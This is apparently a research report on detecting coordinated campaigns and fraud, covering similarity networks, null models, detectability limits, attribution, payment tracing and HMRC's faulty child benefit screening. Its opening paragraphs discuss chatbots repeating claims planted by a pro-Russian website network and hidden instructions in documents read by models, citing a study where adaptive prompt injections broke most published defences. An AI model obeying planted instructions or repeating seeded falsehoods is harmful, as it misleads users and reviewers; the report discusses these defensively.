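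How often chatbots repeat planted claims depends heavily on the questions they are asked. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites 33% of the time. Later that year, academics writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated such claims. They argued that chatbots cite these sites mainly when a subject has little reliable coverage. I find this explanation convincing, and it implies that a low average can conceal a serious problem with obscure subjects, such as a local election or a minor planning dispute.

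Hidden instructions are the easier problem to reduce. A journal or agency can give the model only the text that a human reader would see, and keep the model from making the final decision. It can also require the model to link every point in a summary to the submission it came from, so that staff can check it. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents also helps, but it isn't reliable. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time by adapting the attack to the defence.

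None of this stops a fake news site, whose text is visible and contains no instructions. A chatbot's developer can instead judge the source before the model reads it, for example by checking how long the site has existed and whether it names its owner. But a real local newspaper in its first month may look just as doubtful.

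## When can coordination be told apart from coincidence?

Most detectors treat unusual similarity between inputs as a sign of coordination. But people acting independently often submit similar inputs at similar times too, because they read the same news and keep the same hours. Before calling a group coordinated, an investigator needs to know how much similarity these ordinary causes would produce.

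### Building a similarity network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the procedure that most researchers now follow in some form. It starts with a guess about what coordinated accounts would have in common, such as links to the same websites. The investigator then takes four steps:

1. Record which accounts acted on which items, and leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
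2. Score each pair of accounts by how similar their lists of items are, giving less weight to popular items.
3. Keep only the strongest links.
4. Extract the groups of accounts that are still linked to one another.

Suppose five accounts share news articles. Ana and Ben each share articles 1, 2, 3 and 4. Cal shares 1, 2, 3 and 5, Dee shares 1 and 6, and Eli shares 1 and 7. As in the Telegram study, a pair's score is the number of matches (here, articles in common) divided by the square root of the product of the two accounts' article totals.

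| Pair | Articles in common | Score | Score without article 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 4 | 4/√(4 × 4) = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cal with Ana or Ben | 3 | 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Dee and Eli | 1 | 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.50 | 0 |
| Dee or Eli with anyone else | 1 | 1/√(2 × 4) = 0.35 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.4, the first set of scores puts Ana, Ben and Cal in one group and Dee and Eli in another. But all five accounts shared article 1, and that is all Dee and Eli have in common. Leaving that article out removes their link and keeps the other group. Real detectors usually give items less weight the more popular they are, instead of deleting them.

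Researchers use their judgement to set the cut-off, and their choice can determine which kinds of coordination they detect. In their study of tweets about the war in Gaza, Elmas and colleagues kept only the top one in 100,000 similarity scores. No link based on hashtags, web addresses or images met this cut-off, so all 11 of their groups came from retweets and wording.

Many detectors also require two accounts to act within a set time of each other. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested limits from ten seconds to a day on 14 known influence operations. Short limits picked out tightly synchronised accounts but could miss slower campaigns. Longer limits could catch those, but they also linked people who had merely reposted the same popular post.

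Some traces are so unusual that little statistical analysis is needed to tell coordination from coincidence. On Twitter, a user can give up a handle and another account can take it. Pacheco and colleagues found six accounts that had passed seven handles among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and had apparently tried to raise money from both sides. They also found 23 accounts that took the same handle within five days. Strangers are very unlikely to take turns using one handle, though they may well share the same article.

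### Random data contain groups too

Algorithms that look for groups will find some in almost any network, even a random one. Many search for the division with the highest *modularity*, which measures how many more links fall inside the groups than would be expected by chance. This comparison with chance is unfair because the algorithm reports the best of a vast number of divisions, rather than one chosen in advance.

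Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, calculated the effect of searching for the best division of a network of 200 points in which each pair has a 2% chance of a link. A random division into seven groups would put about eight links inside each group, while the best division into seven typically puts about 36 in each. Peixoto (2021), in *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, ran an algorithm that does this kind of search on a random network of 1,000 points with five links each, and it returned 15 seemingly clear groups.

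Comparing a network with shuffled versions of itself can show that the network is not random, but not which of its groups are real, because a single group can account for the difference. Peixoto (2021), in *Significant community structure via statistical tests?*, showed this by adding one tight group of six points to a random network. The comparison correctly revealed that the network was not random. The algorithm roughly identified the group of six, but it also returned seven groups that did not exist. In a fraud investigation, a result like this would flag seven sets of innocent people along with one real ring.

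### Deciding what counts as coincidence

A *null model* is a statistical description of how inputs would look if the participants acted independently. Investigators use it to calculate a *p-value*, the probability that independent participants would submit inputs at least as similar as those observed. A small p-value means coincidence is a poor explanation.

In a simple null model, each account might pick articles at random. If there are 1,000 articles and each account shares ten, about one pair of accounts in 12,000 will have three or more articles in common. But 10,000 accounts form nearly 50 million pairs, so more than 4,000 pairs would overlap that much by chance. One such pair is therefore very weak evidence of coordination. It is much harder to explain by chance a group in which most pairs overlap that much.

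Accounts also differ in how active they are, and busy accounts overlap more. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) allow for this by shuffling which items go with which accounts while approximately preserving each account's activity and each item's popularity. In data from a Cuban operation, they found two pairs of accounts with almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74, which a fixed cut-off would have treated alike. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the busier pair, meaning that independent accounts as busy as the second pair would nearly always look at least as similar.

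Another way to estimate coincidence is to look at ordinary users. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported that the operations of thirteen states on Twitter had deliberately worked together. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, repeated the comparison with ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time. The operations run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, for example, had seemed close to Qatar's, but their difference from ordinary accounts was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies). None of the links between states passed the test. The states may still have cooperated, since ordinary accounts were available for only some operations, but the earlier evidence no longer looks convincing.

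Timing is harder to model, because people can act at the same moment for innocent reasons, such as having similar daily rhythms or reacting to the same viral post. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, compared four null models that treat these reasons differently. For each item that two accounts had both acted on, they measured the time between the two actions. They then redrew the times 100 times under each null model and counted how often the gap was at least as short as the observed one. This avoids choosing a time limit in advance.

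Two of the null models preserve only the overall period of activity, so lunchtime posting and viral news both count as evidence of coordination. A third preserves each account's daily rhythm, and a fourth preserves the rise and fall of each item's popularity, but none preserves both.

A stricter null model can hide real coordination. If fake accounts cause a post's sudden popularity, a model that accepts the surge as normal will help hide them. Iannucci and colleagues found that the models that best explained ordinary accounts also counted some of the real coordination as normal.

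### How strong must the signal be?

Even with the right null model, a small group can be impossible to find in a large population. Iannucci and colleagues worked out roughly where this happens, using three quantities:

- *n* is the number of accounts compared.
- *k* is the number of accounts in the coordinated group.
- *μ* (mu) is the signal strength, meaning how far the average pair inside the group scores above an independent pair.

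Each pair's score is −ln(*p*) − 1, where *p* is its p-value. Independent pairs have an average score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If *μ* is 1, pairs in the group score one standard deviation higher on average than independent pairs. Their geometric mean p-value is then about 0.14, compared with 0.37 for independent pairs.

An investigator can put the scores in a table with a row and a column for every account. If the group's members were listed next to each other, their raised scores would form a square block. But the investigator doesn't know the order that would put them together, so those scores are scattered across the table.

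For small groups, no test works reliably when *μ* is below

√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)).

Below this boundary, no test can reliably detect the group, in the sense that every test's probability of a false alarm plus its probability of missing the group is at least 0.34, however much computing power it uses.

A fast test works when *μ* is above

√*n* / (*k* − 1).

This *spectral* test weights the accounts so that heavily weighted ones have high scores with one another. The table's largest *eigenvalue* measures the strength of the best such pattern. In pure noise it is about 2√*n*, and a hidden group raises it noticeably only if *μ*(*k* − 1) exceeds √*n*.

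For a group of 50, the size of the population makes a large difference:

| | 100,000 accounts | 2,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Possible groups of 50 | About 10¹⁸⁵ | About 10¹⁰⁰ |
| No test works reliably below | *μ* = 0.56 | *μ* = 0.39 |
| The fast test works above | *μ* = 6.5 | *μ* = 0.91 |
| Typical p-value in the group at the fast test's boundary | 0.0006 | 0.15 |

The lower boundary depends on the number of possible groups, because among 10¹⁸⁵ of them some will by chance look coordinated. It rises slowly with *n*, since its formula contains only the logarithm of *n*. The fast test's boundary rises with the square root of *n*, so it is seven times as high in the larger population as in the smaller one.

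Between the two boundaries, detection may be possible in principle but impractical. Checking every possible group provably works once *μ* is about 1.4 times the lower boundary. For a group of 50 among 100,000, that would mean checking 10¹⁸⁵ groups, which is infeasible, but nobody has proved that a fast test is impossible in this range.

Comparing accounts within a small, relevant pool can therefore work better than comparing all accounts. If *μ* is 2, the fast test would miss 50 coordinated accounts among 100,000 but detect them among 2,000. At that signal strength, the smaller pool must contain at least 24 of the 50 for the test to work. If it contains only ten, *μ* would have to be about 5. An organiser who knows how investigators choose their pools can spread accounts across several of them.

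The formulas assume that the null model is right and that the scores of different pairs are independent. They also assume a single group of known size, whose members all coordinate equally, and a score for every pair of accounts. Real accounts rarely fit these assumptions. Two pairs that share an account have related scores, campaigns have subgroups, and most pairs never act on the same item. Iannucci and colleagues give such pairs a score of zero, which also reduces the noise, so a group below the lower boundary may sometimes still be detectable.

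### The test on 26 operations

Iannucci and colleagues tested the theory on 26 influence operations whose accounts Twitter had identified, along with ordinary accounts that had used the same hashtags. They examined seven kinds of action, including reposts, replies, hashtags and web links, both separately and pooled for each operation, which gave 199 networks. They called detection "impossible" in networks below the lower boundary, "easy" in those above the fast tests' boundary, and "hard" in those between the two.

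They measured success with *F1*, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 gets only 0.18. The researchers gave the spectral method the number of accounts from the operation in each network, and it returned a list of that length. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, so an F1 of 0.66 means about two thirds of the accounts on the list belonged to the operation.

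| What the null model preserves | Networks rated easy | Median F1, impossible | Median F1, hard | Median F1, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active period for each kind of action | 84% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Active period of each account | 81% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Daily rhythm of each account | 54% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Popularity of each item over time | 36% | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The boundaries separated success from failure well. But an investigator could not have sorted the networks this way in advance, because the researchers used the known members of each operation to measure *μ*. The ratings also depend heavily on the null model. Half of the networks showed no signal under the null model that preserves each item's popularity, partly because many posts and links had only two users in the data. Redrawing the times from those two moments can never produce a longer gap, so the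 real gap never looks unusually short.

The crudest null models recovered the operations best, but this may partly reflect the data. The dataset includes at most 100 posts from each ordinary account, all from dates when the operation was active, so their timing may differ from the operation's for reasons unrelated to coordination. Twitter may also have caught mainly the operations that were poorly hidden. Detectors would probably do worse against a careful organiser whose accounts post at ordinary hours.

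The spectral method compares well with earlier ones. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 methods on the same operations, and the best had a median F1 of 0.39 when scored against all of an operation's accounts. Scored the same way, the spectral method reached 0.62 with reposts under its best null model. The comparison is inexact because the spectral method was given the group's size, while the earlier study scored each method on whichever of its groups best matched the operation.

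The most important finding for investigators is that the spectral method can detect a significant pattern and still miss the operation. Under the null model that preserves daily rhythms, 51 networks were in the impossible range. In 46 of them, the method found a pattern significantly stronger than in shuffled data, yet the median F1 was zero. These networks did contain groups of accounts that acted together more than expected under the null model, but the groups were usually not the operation.

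Pooling all seven kinds of action made this especially clear. Only 4% to 22% of the accounts on the typical list belonged to the operation, depending on the null model. Yet the pairs on the list scored 1.5 to 3.8 times as high as pairs from the operation. The other accounts might have been fans, campaigners or members of an operation that Twitter never found, and the statistics are not enough to identify which.

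### Does combining signals help?

An operation may leave several kinds of traces, and combining them could reveal a group too faint to find from any one kind alone. In theory, if a group coordinates equally strongly in *M* independent ways, combining the traces divides both boundaries by √*M*. With seven kinds of action, the fast test's boundary for 50 accounts among 100,000 would fall from 6.5 to 2.4.

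The actual gain was smaller. Pooling the evidence put between 18 and 23 of the 26 operations in the easy range, depending on the null model, but all of them were already easy to detect in at least one kind of action. In the typical operation, pairs of accounts overlapped in an average of only 1.3 of the seven kinds. Different members also did different jobs, so pooling diluted the strongest signal with weaker ones. Elmas and colleagues found similarly little overlap in the Gaza data, where no two accounts were linked by more than one kind of behaviour.

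Silva and colleagues combined evidence from retweets, hashtags and web links by multiplying p-values, first across the three kinds of evidence for each pair of accounts, and then across all of an account's partners. The resulting ranking had a mean AUC of about 0.75 on nine operations. Combining the evidence improved the results only modestly. The AUC was almost perfect for a Venezuelan operation but only 0.34, worse than guessing, for an Iranian one.

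The multiplied figure is useful for ranking accounts, but it is not a probability because the three kinds of evidence are not independent. For example, someone who retweets a campaign is also likely to use its hashtags. The method also ignores timing and shared interests, so a group of keen supporters can look like a covert operation.

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues instead kept each kind of action in its own layer, then searched for groups across the layers. They argue that this makes it harder for an operation to hide behind a mass of irrelevant activity of another kind. Their groups contained few ordinary accounts, but the method tended to split an operation into pieces. Analysing a single kind of action usually gave the closest match to a whole operation. An investigator who doesn't know which traces an organiser has left is probably best off testing each kind of action separately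 as well as all of them together, and allowing for the extra false alarms from running more tests.

### From accounts to applications and claims

None of these studies tested applications or benefit claims. The survey by Mannocci and colleagues covers 122 papers on coordination, all about social media. What follows is therefore inferred from how the methods work.

The biggest difference is repetition. Silva and colleagues could judge an account only if it had at least ten relevant posts and had used at least ten different items that were also used elsewhere. About half of the operations' accounts met these conditions, but fewer than 4% of ordinary accounts did. Somebody who applies for a benefit once a year would not meet them, so comparing applicants by their habits is unlikely to work, because most have no habits on record.

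Rare shared details should transfer better. If twenty applications name the same bank account, an investigator can see the connection without an elaborate model, as with the 23 Twitter accounts that used one handle. The investigator still has to allow for innocent explanations, since couples share bank accounts, shelter residents share an address, and an adviser may put the office phone number on every form. Filing times need the same care, because a deadline makes strangers act at the same time, much as a viral post does.

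Unlike applicants, helpers act repeatedly. If the form names the helper, an investigator doesn't have to search for the group. In the invented benefit programme from the start of this report, there would be 2,000 helpers to test instead of 10¹⁸⁵ possible groups. Under the earlier assumptions, a *μ* of about 0.12 would give an even chance of noticing a broker's 50 similar applications, with about a 5% risk of a false alarm anywhere among the 2,000 helpers. The fast search through all 100,000 applications would need a *μ* of 6.5.

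That calculation shows only that one helper's applications resemble one another, which is also true of an honest adviser's. A fairer null model would be based on other helpers who serve similar clients. Even then, a high score is only a reason to check whether the claims are true.

The advantage of small pools should also carry over, but the obvious way to group cases may not put the coordinated ones together. One college's student-aid applications form a small pool, but they may include only a few of a fraudster's ghost students. Grouping refunds by the account that receives them would bring those students together across colleges.

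## Can investigators find out who is paying?

Detectors of coordinated groups usually find the intermediaries, not the principal who commissioned the campaign. Identifying the principal is known as the *attribution problem*. The largest group that Elmas and colleagues found in tweets about the war in Gaza consisted mostly of retweets, and two of the accounts it retweeted most were associated with Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader at the time. This makes Iran the obvious suspect, but the researchers said that confirming state sponsorship would take more evidence, since people can benefit from a campaign they did not pay for.

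Punishing the visible participants instead can hurt people who did nothing wrong. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) describes a group that Facebook removed in 2018 because a hostile actor had created it to set off a demonstration. Hundreds of real people with a sincere grievance had signed up to attend.

Punishing the beneficiary is risky because a rival may have staged the support. Pamment and Smith warn that an operation can be built to look like somebody else's work. The fake net-neutrality comments cost Broadband for America about 50 cents each. At that price, a company could spend $5,000 on 10,000 clumsy comments praising a competitor, then tip off a journalist so that the competitor gets blamed.

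### What a campaign's design suggests about its sponsor

Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, try to work backwards from a campaign's visible features. In their model, a principal picks a strategy and hires agents, who then try to influence an audience. The principal picks whichever strategy has the highest expected value. In simplified notation, the formula in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* is:

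value = *w* × *U* − (1 − *w*) × *F* − *d* × *s* × *P* − *C*

Here *w* is the chance that the campaign works, *U* is the value of success, and *F* is the loss from failure. *d* is the chance of detection, *s* is the chance of punishment after detection, *P* is the loss from punishment, and *C* is the price of the campaign. Hiring intermediaries lowers *s* because nobody can punish an unidentified sponsor.

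A well-disguised campaign suggests a sponsor with a lot at stake, such as a government meddling abroad or a company with a reputation to protect. Suppose, for illustration, that a plain campaign has an 80% chance of detection and a disguised one 20%, and that half of all detections lead to punishment. Disguise then cuts the chance of punishment from 40% to 10%. If it costs an extra $20,000, it is worth buying only for a sponsor who would lose more than about $67,000 if punished.

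Thiele and colleagues also use a campaign's scale (its duration and its number of accounts, posts and platforms) and the elaborateness of its content as signs of how much money the sponsor has. They rate campaigns as high or low on scale, elaborateness and disguise, which gives eight types. One extreme includes Russian-linked operations that impersonated Black Lives Matter activists on several platforms for long periods. The other includes accounts that posted identical messages during the Syrian civil war and hardly tried to hide it. Thiele and colleagues trust these features more than a campaign's message, which may be deliberately misleading.

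The model can narrow a list of suspects but can't identify which one is paying. Researchers have found coordinated link-sharing in support of the German party AfD and still do not know who was behind it, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026). Clients usually outsource campaigns, so a campaign's style may reflect the contractor's habits more than the client's. Language models also weaken the inference. If they cut the extra cost of disguise in the example to $2,000, disguise would be worth buying for anyone with more than about $6,700 to lose.

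### Following the money

Tracing payments to study these businesses goes back to research on spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied nearly a billion web addresses advertised in spam between August and October 2010. They placed more than 100 orders with the shops behind those addresses, which sold medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software. Their card issuer helped them identify the banks that received the money. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam advertising them.

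Most of the spammers were intermediaries who earned a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale. They could replace a blocked web address for under a dollar, and a blocked server cheaply. The shops needed a bank account that could take card payments. Getting one took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. When the researchers ordered again over the next four months, some shops had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

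That result shows that few banks were willing to serve these sellers, but it doesn't show that closing accounts would stop the trade. A better test began in November 2011, when brand owners started reporting individual sellers' accounts to the card network. Some of the same researchers were still buying from these businesses, so they could see what happened after an account stopped being used.

| Next order from the same business | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
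|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints drove sellers to new banks but seem to have put few sellers out of business. The complaints worked better against pirated software, where one manufacturer pursued every seller and reported each new account. Six of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints had no later successful orders, compared with 8 of the 44 that drew no complaints. The numbers are small, but sellers' messages from the time also described programmes closing.

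Sellers also adapted. Two software businesses kept their banks by dropping the products of the manufacturer that had complained. Pharmacies mislabelled their sales as cosmetics or groceries. Some also demanded identity documents from new customers, which made test purchases harder but drove away real buyers. The test purchases ended in 2012, so they can't show whether any closure lasted for years. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a study of payment and advertising bans, warns that cutting off payment can also hurt lawful businesses.

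A payment trail leads to an account, and the account's owner may be a shell company. Two businesses that share an account may have the same owner or may just use the same payment processor.

In spam and benefit fraud, money flows to the principal, so investigators can follow it forwards. When a principal buys comments or reviews, investigators have to start with somebody who was paid and work back. That is difficult if the payment was in cryptocurrency, although NATO StratCom COE found that sellers of fake engagement still accepted Visa and Apple Pay after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

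### Posing as a customer or a recruit

Investigators can get around some of these problems by joining the market. For *The Fault in the Stars*, Oak and Shafiq (2021) posed as American shoppers in Facebook groups and offered five-star Amazon reviews in exchange for refunds. Eight agents, who recruit reviewers for sellers on commission, sent them spreadsheets listing about 1,600 products.

Six of the agents had also left material such as training videos and leader boards in the shared files. The leader boards showed how many reviews each agent had obtained and what bonus they had earned. People in the trade need records like these because they don't trust one another. A reviewer has to send screenshots of the order and the published review before the seller pays. These precautions stop intermediaries from cheating the principal, but they also create evidence against the principal.

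The list is strong evidence that an agent was recruiting reviewers for each product on it. It is weaker evidence of who hired the agent, because a rival of the seller could have done so. If investigators completed a purchase, they would also learn which account sent the refund, and could try to match that account to the seller.

Oak and Shafiq identified several sellers and brands but did not name them, because the sellers might have traced the leak to the agents and reviewers who had answered the researchers' questions. A regulator that uses such evidence in public could expose its informants in the same way.

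### What the price of a fake account reveals

Investigators can track the price of verifying accounts without infiltrating the vendors. Most platforms confirm a new account by texting a code, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell the use of a phone number to receive it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of these prices in December 2025. The index tracks vendors' daily prices and stock for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the research paper behind it.

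| Country | Average price of one verification, July 2024 to July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

At those prices, verifying 1,000 accounts would cost about $4,930 in Japan and $100 in Britain. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. The actual cost is higher than the advertised price because many verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one big vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

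The researchers also looked at the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link to elections for platforms like Facebook and Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign aimed at voters in one country needs numbers from that country, while a fake Facebook account can come from anywhere.

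This pattern fits a rise in demand from political campaigns, but prices can't identify the buyers. Scammers use the same vendors and may also be busier around elections. State operations may not appear in the index because they often use their own infrastructure. The index is more useful for testing policy. For example, Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and if it works, British verifications should become scarcer or more expensive.

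### Shared servers and borrowed conclusions

Two campaigns that use the same server, web address or software may have the same operator. The fewer other people who use it, the stronger the evidence. NauNet, a Russian company, had registered almost 40% of the web addresses in the spam study. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that a suspect runs a spam campaign whose addresses came from NauNet, then learns that the suspect uses NauNet too. About 40% of unrelated spammers would also use it, so the discovery multiplies the odds by at most 2.5 and raises the chance to no more than about 12%. Sharing a private server that only a handful of people could log in to would be far better evidence.

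Even unusual overlaps can be misleading. Levchenko and colleagues found groups of servers that supported several supposedly separate businesses. One spammer might have been advertising for all of them, or several spammers might have hired the same supplier. Residential proxies make the problem worse because one service may carry traffic for hundreds of unrelated groups.

Platforms can see evidence that outsiders can't, such as who created an account and from where, but they rarely publish it. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations. Of these, 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, ten added evidence to an outside attribution, and four named nobody. Researchers often learn from a platform who was responsible, then look for public evidence that fits. In one case, the analysis firm Graphika said it could not independently verify a platform's claim about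 Russian military intelligence. Several reports that name the same sponsor may therefore all depend on one company's unpublished data.

### Insiders and seized records

Records from inside an operation, such as Lloyd and Strong's text messages, are usually the best evidence of what its principal knew. They can also correct what investigators infer from outside. *PharmaLeaks*, by McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, examined records from online pharmacy businesses and found that one of them, GlavMed, had tried many payment processors and soon dropped the unreliable ones. A test buyer who ordered once a month could easily have missed those short-lived processors.

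Investigators usually need a suspect before they can search an office or demand messages, so evidence obtained this way tends to come late. Leaks can come earlier, but whoever leaked the files may have altered them or left some out, and an insider who testifies may be hoping for a lighter sentence. Governments also withhold a lot. In the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election, the section on influence operations was the most heavily redacted, with 46% blacked out.

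### How much proof is enough?

An official deciding what to do about a suspicious input often doesn't need to know who paid for it.

| Decision | What has to be shown | Must the principal be known? |
|---|---|---|
| Give a comment or review less weight | That it probably isn't an independent opinion | No |
| Refuse a benefit claim | Usually, that the claimant is more likely than not ineligible | No |
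| Convict the principal of fraud | That this person knowingly took part, beyond reasonable doubt | Yes |

These decisions require different facts, not just different amounts of evidence. In the hypothetical benefit programme, officials could not fairly refuse a client's claim just because the broker looked suspicious, since the client might be eligible. To convict the broker, prosecutors would have to prove that he knew the claims were false.

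To disqualify someone from US food assistance for a deliberate violation, an agency needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not" but lower than the criminal one. Publicly accusing a sponsor also risks a libel suit. Pamment and Smith note that platforms often hedge by blaming "individuals associated with" a government or party, which leaves it unclear whether anyone in charge gave an order.

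### When the beneficiary denies knowing

The main objection is that a beneficiary can hire a contractor, ask no questions and later deny knowing what the contractor did. This defence has helped governments as well as the companies behind Broadband for America. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", belonged to the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin and not to the state, which let Vladimir Putin distance himself from it. In 2023 Prigozhin said that he had founded the agency, but that did not prove Putin had directed its work.

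Test purchases can undermine a denial. Some pharmacy businesses claimed that they did not allow spam and that spammers had stolen their shop designs. Levchenko and colleagues bought from the sites that GlavMed and another large business, RX-Promotion, promoted on their own forums. These orders had the same banks, email templates and order-number formats as orders from the spam-advertised shops. These matches are hard to explain if the spammers were impostors, though they don't prove that managers approved each campaign.

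The law also has several answers to a principal who avoids finding out:

- **Wilful blindness.** In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), the US Supreme Court explained when deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge. The defendant must have believed that there was a high probability of the fact in question and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness is not enough.
- **Recklessness.** The US False Claims Act, a civil law, covers people who recklessly disregard whether a claim for government money is true. It requires no proof that they specifically intended to defraud anyone. This could reach a brokerage that ignored obvious signs of false enrolments, but not a company that paid for fake comments, since a comment is not a claim for money.
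- **A duty to notice.** The US rule on fake reviews covers a business that buys reviews it "should have known" were false.
- **A duty to prevent.** Since September 2025, a large organisation in Britain has been criminally liable if an employee, agent or contractor commits fraud intending to benefit it. Prosecutors need not prove that its managers knew. The organisation can defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

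The British approach deals most directly with the contractor problem, because ignorance is no longer a defence. It also gives organisations some protection against being framed, since the fraudster must have been providing services for the organisation, and a crowd secretly hired by a rival would not have been. But investigators still have to connect the contractor to the client, and the offence excludes small firms, including many of the brokerages that file benefit applications.

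## What does screening every applicant cost, and does it find the organisers?

Tracing a sponsor usually begins after the money has gone, so benefit agencies try to stop false claims earlier. One way is *mass screening*, collecting and scoring data on every applicant to find the few who cheat. Agencies match applications with other organisations' records, as the US health insurance marketplace does, and use *risk scoring*, in which a statistical model estimates how likely an application is to be wrong.

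### The case for checking everyone

Some fraud can be detected only by comparing records. A caseworker reading a single health insurance application could not have known that its Social Security number was already on more than 125 other policies. A claimant who hides savings will not volunteer the bank statement that shows them. Comparing records can also help honest people, because a mistake caught after a month leaves them with a much smaller debt than one caught after three years.

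The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024–25, according to its *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026). That figure includes honest mistakes by claimants and the department as well as fraud. DWP already checks wages against tax records, but it has no quick way to check savings or time spent abroad, which also affect eligibility. When ministers introduced a bill in January 2025 to get such data from banks, they expected its powers to save £1.5 billion over five years. That is about 3% of what DWP would overpay in that time at the 2024–25 rate.

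Such forecasts depend on what officials count as saved. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit, which normally stops after eight weeks abroad. BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* reports that HMRC began comparing its records with travel data to find families who had left, and that the government hoped to save £350 million over five years. Officials estimated that early trials had prevented about £17 million in overpayments. That is about £6,500 per case using the 2,600 flagged cases in IBTimes UK's *HMRC Child Benefits Crackdown Backfires*, but £3,400 using the 5,000 suspected cases in PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026).

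A family with two children gets about £2,200 a year, so either way the estimate seems to include payments that families would have received in later years. Counting those payments is reasonable if the family has emigrated, but there is no saving if the match is wrong.

### Britain's child benefit match

HMRC extended the checks to the whole country in August 2025 and stopped payments to about 23,800 families. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that HMRC later accepted it had wrongly stopped payments to 13,700 of them. HMRC found about 9,600 ineligible, a precision of about 40%, and had 500 cases left to resolve.

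The travel data included flights that people had booked but never taken. One family missed theirs because a child had a seizure at the departure gate. Families in Northern Ireland who flew home through Dublin seemed never to have returned, because the Home Office gets no data from that airport. The pilot had covered 200,000 people, but probably only 140 of the cases it examined were in Northern Ireland, too few to reveal the problem. HMRC had also dropped an early check of payroll records, which would have shown that some of the parents were still working in Britain.

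Even 40% may be too high. As of January 2026, HMRC had confirmed only 1,109 families as non-compliant. Another 5,600 had not replied, and HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Many probably had, but the original letters contained 73 questions and required medical records, school reports and bank statements. HMRC would have counted an eligible parent who gave up as having emigrated. In the pilot, appeals overturned about 14% of the findings of ineligibility. The same rate here would lower the precision to about 35%.

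HMRC has since restored the payroll check. It also gives families longer to reply and no longer suspends payments at the start.

### Rare fraud and small error rates

Better data would have helped HMRC, but when fraud is rare, even a good detector can flag more honest applications than fraudulent ones. Suppose the invented benefit programme uses a detector that catches 90% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent applications and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. Staff then have 5,850 applications to investigate, of which only about 15% are fraudulent.

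The same detector gives very different results at other base rates:

| Fraudulent share of 100,000 applications | Frauds flagged | Honest people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

If 1% of people are committing fraud and the detector catches 90% of them, it can wrongly flag only 0.9% of honest people if half of its flags are to be correct. HMRC compared the records of more than six million families and stopped payments to only 0.4% of them, but most of those stops were wrong.

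A flag only starts an enquiry, but clearing the 4,950 honest people, at three hours each, would keep about nine investigators busy for a year. If one in ten of those people gave up instead of answering questions, 495 would lose money they were entitled to, more than half the number of frauds the detector caught.

### Why a score finds the claimant and misses the broker

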